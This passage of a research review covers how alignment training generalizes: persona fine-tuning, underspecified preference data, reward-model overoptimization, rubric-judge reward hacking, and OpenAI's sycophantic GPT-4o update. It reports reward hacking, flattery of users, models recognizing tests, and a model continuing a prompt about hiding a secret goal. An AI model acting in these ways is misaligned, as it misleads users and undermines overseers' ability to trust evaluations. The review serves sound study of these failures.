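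In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples, all from one category, either harassment or illegal activity. Another model had rewritten the safety answers to follow one of four constitutions: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue-ethical or subordinate to humans. On a general safety test, even the worst of the eight fine-tuned models gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. The models also improved on categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

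A habit of refusing suspicious requests could explain those gains, so Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Consequentialist training made models more utilitarian and less deontological, and deontological training did the reverse, which is hard to explain by refusals alone. The other two cases were less informative, because the original model already favored virtue ethics and the subordinate models' results were unclear.

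This is good evidence that the effects of narrow good training can spread, but it comes from one small model that had a lot of room to improve. A model that misbehaves 2% of the time on a test can improve by at most 2 points but worsen by up to 98. Even if good and bad training were equally powerful, an ordinary test would show a large decline from bad training and a barely visible improvement from good training. *may research note* corrects for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts the same as one from 10% to 55%.

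There are also reasons to expect a real asymmetry. Pretraining text contains many vivid evil AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Some traits that developers want, such as comfort with being switched off, rarely appear in fiction. But the same text also contains many helpful professionals, and Marks and colleagues cite evidence that the Assistant is built largely from them.

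Bad acts are also more revealing than good ones. Suppose a good character behaves well 99.9% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time, because even malicious people mostly act normally. One bad act then shifts the odds toward malice by a factor of 100, and it takes about 44 good acts to shift them back. So the persona selection model, taken literally, doesn't predict that good and bad training examples have equal effects, though good training can still outweigh bad through quantity or by using hard cases in which a malicious character would probably act badly.

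Good behavior might not spread by the same mechanism as bad behavior, either. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning partly damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, some of the bad behavior results from damage that has no obvious counterpart in good training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and find that misbehavior is strongest on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Good behavior that spread in this way would weaken on less similar prompts, where robustness matters most. As *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

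Measurement adds another bias. A judge can easily spot a model that praises dictators, but has a much harder time telling whether a polite, truthful model has become more deeply honest or has only learned to sound that way. Finding out requires testing the model in difficult situations it hasn't trained on.

### Training on the situations that matter most

Broad alignment training tends to include those situations. If developers train a model on whether to evade human control, its good behavior in similar tests no longer shows that its values generalize. Critics regard this as the ordinary mistake of testing on the training data. They want developers to reserve some measure of what a model is really thinking and never train on it or anything much like it. Kutasov and colleagues offer some support for this view. They found that training on scenarios built like their own tests improved the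 test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Some critics also suspect that such artificial scenarios teach models to recognize when someone is testing them.

Defenders reply that it would be strange to train only on unimportant situations and hope that the lessons reach the important ones. One defender notes that parents don't usually avoid teaching children how to behave in some situations just to have a fair test later, but admits that the analogy isn't clean. Developers can also examine a training setup and judge whether it is more likely to reward good behavior or well-hidden bad behavior. Such a judgment is weaker evidence than a held-out test, since intuitions about what training will produce are often wrong.

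The two sides partly have different goals, because the training that makes a model safest may not be the training that best shows whether it is safe. Developers can pursue both goals by holding out whole kinds of situations from training instead of random examples. Anthropic used a version of this with AI agents that search for fixes to alignment failures. The agents could optimize against some safety benchmarks over many attempts, but the researchers judged the best method on a separate benchmark and in open-ended audits. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the targeted problem and worked beyond the benchmarks used to develop them. This protection lasts only as long as the results of the final tests don't guide further training, because each time developers revise a method that failed an audit, the audit becomes a little more like training data.

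## The case that the content of the data decides

On a third view, the content of the preference data matters more to robustness than the strength of optimization or the amount of training. A set of comparisons usually fits several explanations of why people chose as they did, and those explanations can imply opposite behavior in a new situation. If they all fit equally well, a lower loss isn't evidence for one over another. Robustness then depends on which explanations the data rule out and which of the remaining ones the model tends to adopt.

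Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Eisenstein and colleagues use the term for training that gives reliable results on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but variable results on data of another kind. They take it from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020).

### An ambiguity that more data leaves in place

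*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare assistant that observes someone choosing doctors. The person always picks those who spend more time explaining treatments, even if the wait is longer. By coincidence, all of these doctors practice family medicine. If the assistant concludes that the person wants explanations, it will recommend a cardiologist who explains well, but if it concludes that the person likes family physicians, it may recommend a family physician who explains nothing.

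Suppose a reward model gives a doctor $a$ points for explaining and $b$ points for practicing family medicine. Every comparison so far has set a doctor with both qualities against a doctor with neither, so the loss on each depends only on the sum:

$$L = -\log \sigma(a+b)$$

The loss is 0.018 whether all 4 points go to explaining, all go to family medicine, or the two split them evenly. A thousand more comparisons of this kind would help us estimate the total more precisely, but not how to divide it.

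If the person now chooses between a cardiologist who explains and a family physician who doesn't, the gap is $a-b$. The person has a 98% chance of choosing the cardiologist if explaining earns all 4 points, and a 2% chance if family medicine earns them. One choice of the cardiologist therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 55 toward explaining, rather than family medicine, as the source of the points.

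Without that comparison, a tighter fit can make the model more confident in a mistake. In a simple linear model that starts from zero and learns by gradient descent, a feature represented twice as strongly contributes four times as much to the score. If family medicine is that feature, a total of 4 points splits into 0.8 for explaining and 3.2 for family medicine, and the cardiologist's chance is 8%. If training continues until the total is 8 points, the loss falls from 0.018 to 0.0003 and the cardiologist's chance falls to 0.8%.

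### Rare comparisons that separate the explanations

Real data seldom confound two qualities perfectly. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers answers that vary in two qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions, which have a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If one answer is better on both, the choice reveals nothing about how the person weighs them. The share of comparisons in which each answer wins on one quality is

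$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This is half of all comparisons when the qualities are unrelated, 14% when $\rho = 0.9$ and 4.5% when $\rho = 0.99$. More data of the same kind helps here, but slowly.

Rare comparisons that distinguish between two possible preferences help only if the model fits them, so how tightly it fits the data matters. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 distinguishes a preference for explaining from a preference for family medicine. A reward model that rewards only family medicine still ranks 99.9% of the pairs correctly, and its average loss is 0.022 instead of 0.018. Training that stops a little early could easily produce this model.

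Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The cheese is somewhere else in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training may stop once the mouse's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a mouse that always heads for the corner can pass as fully trained. Reducing $\varepsilon$ can rule that mouse out, but not if the cheese is in the corner of every training maze.

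Their remedy is to change the mazes. An adversary selects the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result, and training concentrates on them. In theory, this guarantees near-optimal behavior on any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing algorithms of this type went wrong less often than standard training but sometimes still did. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual mazes, which preference data may lack.

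Developers can choose comparisons in a similar way. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a simulated robot arm to test a method that identifies which features of a task human demonstrations have left unclear, such as how close a coffee cup may come to a person. The method then selects pairs of movements to ask about in order to clarify those features. With few questions, it did up to 30.8% better than a standard method of choosing questions.

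Some evidence of the same kind comes from language models. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) kept the training setup fixed and changed the pool of answers used to make the comparisons. For safety tasks, keeping more mediocre answers in the pool improved accuracy, apparently because it produced more comparisons between harmful and acceptable answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found that reward models trained on two safety-focused datasets separated preferred from rejected answers by reasonably large margins, but did worse on a test of general instruction-following than a model trained on a third dataset whose comparisons were closer to the test. These three datasets also differ in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

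### What the model brings to the data

When the data fit several explanations, which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

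Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied 108 small agents that learned to reach colored shapes in mazes. Given new objects, the agents tended to choose by shape more than color. Goals learned in the first stage of training also persisted after a later stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new features of the later goal, so reversing the order of the stages could change what an agent ended up pursuing.

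The effect of preference training similarly depends on what a model learned earlier. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, on the same comparisons with the same settings. They then had the reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". Evidently, the comparisons were consistent with both tendencies. Anthropic also found that identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences taught models different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

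Christian and colleagues varied training steps and data separately. In a run that made two passes through about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through the run, before the first pass ended. The second pass didn't close it. With more data, about 100,000 comparisons, the gap became small, but reward models built on Qwen, another model family, still differed from both.

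### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether models favor a value or a surface feature when both explain someone's choices equally well. They used 11 values, including honesty, justice and avoiding harm, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address. Crowdworkers helped select pairs that seemed shallow and in which neither option was obviously better.

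Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 combinations of values, surface features and settings, and asked each of nine models about 12,000 questions. Each prompt shows the model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In one case, the user always chooses a legal assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback over one that corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. The test question swaps the surface features, so that the assistant that avoids harm now gives feedback only when necessary, and the model must predict which assistant the user would choose.

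On average, the models followed the value in 30% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. Rates ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the larger model did better in two of five matched pairs. Telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, and their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

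The number of examples made almost no difference. Models followed the value 31% of the time with the smallest set and 30% with 20 or 40 examples. This is expected from the doctor example, since every added choice fits both explanations and so doesn't favor either one. The models were still using the examples, or they would have scored close to 50%.

The 30% is harder to interpret. The examples support the surface feature as well as they support the value, so a model that follows the surface feature hasn't misread them. People didn't take the main test, so it is unknown whether they would infer the value more often. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants which value a user held, the participants predicted the choice that fit it 91% of the time, and models given the same information did so 95% of the time. So the models can apply a stated value but usually don't infer it from choices.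 The result also varied by value, from well below average for honesty to 51% for respect for tradition, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

The benchmark's main limit as evidence about tight fitting is that the examples were only in the prompt, so they changed no weights. It therefore shows what finished models infer about a user, which may be a clue to their inductive biases, but not what they would learn from fine-tuning on the same choices.

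### Evidence from trained models

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can also teach a model accidental patterns. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It could evidently do the sum, but something in the wording triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Murray and colleagues traced similar failures in Tülu 3 to its supervised fine-tuning data, where certain kinds of phrasing often appeared with certain kinds of response. Many of the patterns they studied persisted through the preference training and reinforcement learning that followed.

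Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with preference data in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They used DPO to train models on 49 values separately, with 4,000 comparisons for each, and measured how each run changed behavior on 66 values. The amount of data was constant, but the side effects differed from value to value. Similarity between two values' wording barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted them much better, with a correlation of about 0.45. What a model learns from a comparison therefore depends partly on what it already associates with that comparison, which developers can't tell from the description of a value.

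The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted replies that violated those values into the model's side of a conversation. Models trained on more coherent sets, as measured by internal activity, returned to their values more often afterward (a correlation of 0.43). The effect is moderate and comes from one model, but it matters because underspecification alone explains which behavior a model learns, not how well that behavior persists.

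### Replies from the other two views

People who worry about overoptimization can accept all of this and still see optimization as the main problem. Ambiguity in the data does no harm while the policy writes answers on which the explanations that fit the data agree, but hard optimization moves it toward answers on which they disagree. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features and noisy choices made a model more likely to learn the wrong reward. Optimizing that reward then led to behavior outside the training range, with high learned reward and low true reward.

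Developers also can't write comparisons against shortcuts they haven't thought of, and even familiar ones such as answer length are hard to remove. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries doubled in length when the score measured overall quality, but became too short when it measured factual consistency. The data determined the direction of the error, as the content view predicts. But weaker optimization limits both errors even if no one has identified them.

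Supporters of more alignment training argue instead that broad data contain separating cases that nobody had to design. The shrinking gap between Llama and Gemma supports this view. They can add that a model's leanings are often sensible. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), GPT-3 models given examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well strongly favored sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. If pretraining usually makes the intended explanation the natural one, ordinary comparisons may be enough to select it. The Deep Value Benchmark suggests that this can't be taken for granted.

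This reply is partly a concession, because variety is a property of content. The remaining dispute is whether broad data will include the right cases on its own or developers must look for them.

The content view is hard to test because any two datasets differ in some way, so its supporters can attribute almost any result to content afterward. It makes a risky prediction when the content stays the same. Suppose researchers fine-tuned models on choices like those in the Deep Value Benchmark, with no cases that separate the value from the surface feature. More passes, a lower $\beta$ or more choices of the same kind shouldn't turn a model that follows the surface feature into one that follows the value. If they did, content alone couldn't explain the change, and tightness would have made the difference. The view would be equally damaged if researchers added plenty of separating comparisons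 and the model fitted them but still followed the surface feature in new situations. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave such fine-tuning experiments to future work.

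## How true quality changes as optimization against a reward model grows

Any reward model trained on comparisons will overrate some answers, and strong enough optimization will find them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early measurement, using human judges, of how much optimization this takes. The researchers trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts against the same reward model, but varied the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from their starting point than others. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

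The researchers also selected summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic score that measures word overlap with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only by imitation. For summaries from a model trained with human feedback, the match fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

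### A curve traced with a simulated judge

Human judgments cost too much to trace the whole curve, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model instead of human raters. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and held out a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

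One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model is also a reward model and makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole definition above the correct answer, a sponge.

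Gao and colleagues measured distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The average gold score, counted from zero at the starting policy, followed one formula for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the improvement wears off. The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from theory. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-*n* formula, which they chose after seeing data only up to the best of 1,000, then predicted the results up to the best of 60,000.

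### Where the peak lies

True quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives the peak's distance and height as

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

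(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score for best-of-*n*, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, true quality under best-of-*n* peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain, which happens at $d = 5$, would take an impractical 200 billion or so samples per prompt.

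Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows in proportion to the steps. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, quality peaks at $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of 20 nats, and is back where it started at $d = 12.2$. A run that takes 2.7 times as many steps as it needed to reach the peak therefore loses everything it gained. But when Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by proxy score instead of KL divergence, the curves looked much more alike and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak, so its growth in KL divergence doesn't make it the worse method.

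True quality doesn't have to fall under every reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a proof that under best-of-*n* and similar methods, average true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as optimization increases. Besides the familiar rise and then fall, quality could therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, or fall and then rise.

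The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 0 for the half of answers with the lowest proxy scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Average quality is then 0.49 for a single answer, 0.92 for the best of 5, 0.08 for the best of 300 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The result does hold for best-of-*n* if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That condition is plausible for a reward model that is reliable up to some score and misleading above it. In that case, a developer is right to stop at the first real decline.

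### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues first varied the proxy's size, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed and $\beta$ fell. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent of the peak formula, a modest drop in $\beta$ has a large effect. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height by 25%. Gao and colleagues interpret $\beta$ mostly as the damage from extrapolation, so on their view larger reward models extrapolate better.

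More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues suspected that a proxy's held-out loss determines how much optimization it can withstand, whether it reached that loss through model size or data. They call their evidence weak, but the hypothesis fits their finding that repeated passes over the same comparisons gained nothing. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought held-out loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. In this setting, then, it is safer to fit the policy closely to a reward model that better predicts the judge's preferences on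 new pairs. This can't always hold, because a proxy with rare, large errors can have a very low loss and still fail under optimization.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but that score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers just two sizes, so the result is only suggestive.

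### What the KL penalty does to the curve

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning helped the gold score no more than stopping early would have. Policies trained with strong, weak or no penalties had about the same gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, and the penalty only made them stop moving away from it sooner. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left it out of their other runs. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

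*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. This is compatible with what Gao and colleagues found, because they compared policies at equal distance, while the later experiment compared finished policies. An unpenalized run that continues to the end passes the peak in gold score, and a penalized one may settle before it. We would expect both results if the penalty is a way of stopping, which is valuable to a developer who can't see the gold score and doesn't know where it peaks.

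A policy's distance from its starting point is also only a rough guide to the risk of overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of answers on which the reward model has training data. This method avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where the ordinary KL penalty had already failed. The risk evidently depends on the direction in which the policy moves as well as how far it moves.

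*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the harm from a faulty proxy without fixing the proxy. The paper also notes that some large reinforcement learning runs now omit the penalty. Its main example used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, where there is presumably less to exploit. In the pessimism experiment, the penalty also became a disadvantage once the reward model was built to score unfamiliar answers cautiously.

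### How slowly the ceiling rises with data

Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for the amount of data. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved in September 2026 supplies one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their proof, which assumes independent normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a starting policy ignorant of them, takes the lower of two ceilings.

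The first ceiling comes from the limit on KL divergence from the original distribution. Shifting the whole distribution raises the average of a normal variable by $\Delta$ with the least possible divergence, $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. A limit of $K$ nats therefore allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second ceiling comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons give the policy some information about roughly $2pM$ relevant answers, and the rest have only average expected quality. At best, the policy picks the best of these $2pM$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The policy can also pick an answer outside the data, which adds one option and makes the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

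Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the ceiling. With $M$ comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and learn their full ranking. For large datasets and budgets, picking from the top of that ranking achieves at least 71% of the ceiling.

Adding data raises the ceiling slowly because the ceiling depends on the amount of data through a logarithm. With full overlap between prompts ($p = 1$), every comparison is informative about every prompt. The ceiling is then 4.45 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 5.39 with 1,000,000, so a hundred times the data raises it by about 21%. Raising it another 21% would take about 850 million comparisons.

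Because a KL budget beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ is wasted, the budget should grow with $\log M$, or by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in comparisons. For best-of-*n*, where KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, this means *n* should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer who increases the budget more slowly misses some of the possible improvement. But nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the rule gives how fast to increase the budget but not how large it should be at the start.

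This proof does not imply that true quality falls as optimization continues. An ideal proxy would score each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, and a policy optimized against it would have an average true reward equal to its average proxy reward. Past the useful budget, true reward would level off. The observed declines must therefore come from reward models that use their data less well than the ideal proxy would.

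### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached at any *n*. They then repeated the measurement by reweighting the same answers to approximate ideal reinforcement learning, without training any policies.

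The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score with clean labels, and roughly 95% to 96% when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, so the sharply diminishing returns look solid. The square root of the logarithm is less certain, because a plain $\log M$ did almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better once that proxy's labels were noisy. The data clearly favored the square root only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The fits also left the starting level and slope free, so they tested the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain that the theory allows.

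The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The larger datasets were therefore more varied as well as bigger, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on a handful of prompts might help much less.

### Fresh comparisons in practice

The prediction of Gao and colleagues that the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons over $k$ rounds grows with $\log k$ follows directly from their formula. If each round covers a distance of $d/k$ and starts with an equally good reward model, it contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and $k$ such rounds add up to

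$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The second round then adds $0.69\,\beta d$ to the final score, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions each round. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and for most variants the gains tailed off after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round regardless of what they tried. This broadly matches the diminishing returns that the formula predicts, although they didn't fit the formula to their results.

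Fresh data may not be the only thing that helps. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. The pooled data were four times as large by the end, so part of the benefit probably came from volume. Restarting from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could go, while policies that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The formula assumes that distances add up from round to round and that a bad round does no lasting damage.

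### The same pattern with language models as judges

Many developers now replace the reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt. The policy is still optimizing an imperfect score, though not one learned from preference data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, varying only the judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

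Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the policy's newly earned credits the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On HealthBench, an outside test, the score with the weak judge showed the familiar rise and fall, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score with the strong judge was still rising at the end of training.

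The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. As training continued, the same exploits became more frequent and no new ones appeared.

Using a strong judge fixed only part of the problem. When other strong models compared answers without seeing the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong judge. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, apparently because the rubrics mostly rewarded including content. Whether true quality had started to fall therefore depends on the measure, since it was still rising on HealthBench but had fallen in the other models' overall judgment.

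All these studies rely on the gap between two imperfect judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends this practice by arguing that a judge that is always too generous by the same amount only shifts its whole curve up, which can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. This defense works only for a constant bias. If the gold judge dislikes long answers more than people do, and training makes answers longer, its scores will fall even if people are no less satisfied.

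### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

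A made-up example shows how a small change in weights can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.6 points below a candid one on the primary signal and 1 point above it on the thumbs signal. With a weight of 0.5 on thumbs, flattery loses by 0.1 points, and with a weight of 0.7 it wins by 0.1. Fitting the reward more tightly amplifies errors in the weights along with everything else in the reward. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by 1.2 when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1 and by 55 when it is 0.05.

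OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results instead. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same feedback that had entered the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the feedback was misleading. In Gao and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was checking the proxy against itself. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

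This is good evidence that a deployed model can go wrong by optimizing its reward too well. It is weaker evidence about how quality changes as optimization increases. OpenAI changed the content of the reward, along with how the model used memory and fresher data, and it hasn't reported quality at different amounts of optimization. Its account of the causes is also an early assessment, without experiments that remove one change at a time. The case therefore fits equally well with the view that the outcome depends on what the reward contains, not on how strongly the model is optimized against it.

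### Familiar prompts, unfamiliar answers

The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, and the experiments also used ordinary requests. Gao and colleagues drew their prompts from one broad pool of instructions. In the study by Aouad and colleagues, coding made up 32.5% of the training prompts and 33.6% of the test prompts. As optimization increases, the answers become less like any the judges compared, but the kinds of questions stay the same. A peak at 20 nats therefore marks where quality starts to fall on familiar requests. If the policy were acting as an agent with access to someone's email, quality could start to fall earlier, later or not at all.

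The summarization policies trained on Reddit posts also wrote good summaries of news articles, and one came close to a model of the same size trained on news. But the researchers measured this only for finished policies, not at each level of optimization. *Rubric Dropout* uses a design that could fill this gap. Every 20 training steps, it grades the policy on scenarios unlike those in training, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. Applying this design to preference-trained reward models and to tasks with tools would show whether true quality peaks earlier or later in new situations than in familiar ones.

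## Whether a closer fit to the comparisons gives a better policy

With RLHF, developers can fit a reward model closely to the comparisons and still optimize the policy only lightly against it. DPO combines the two steps, so every improvement in fit also changes what the policy writes. This makes DPO the most direct test of whether a closer fit gives a better policy, and the evidence suggests that the benefit ends early.

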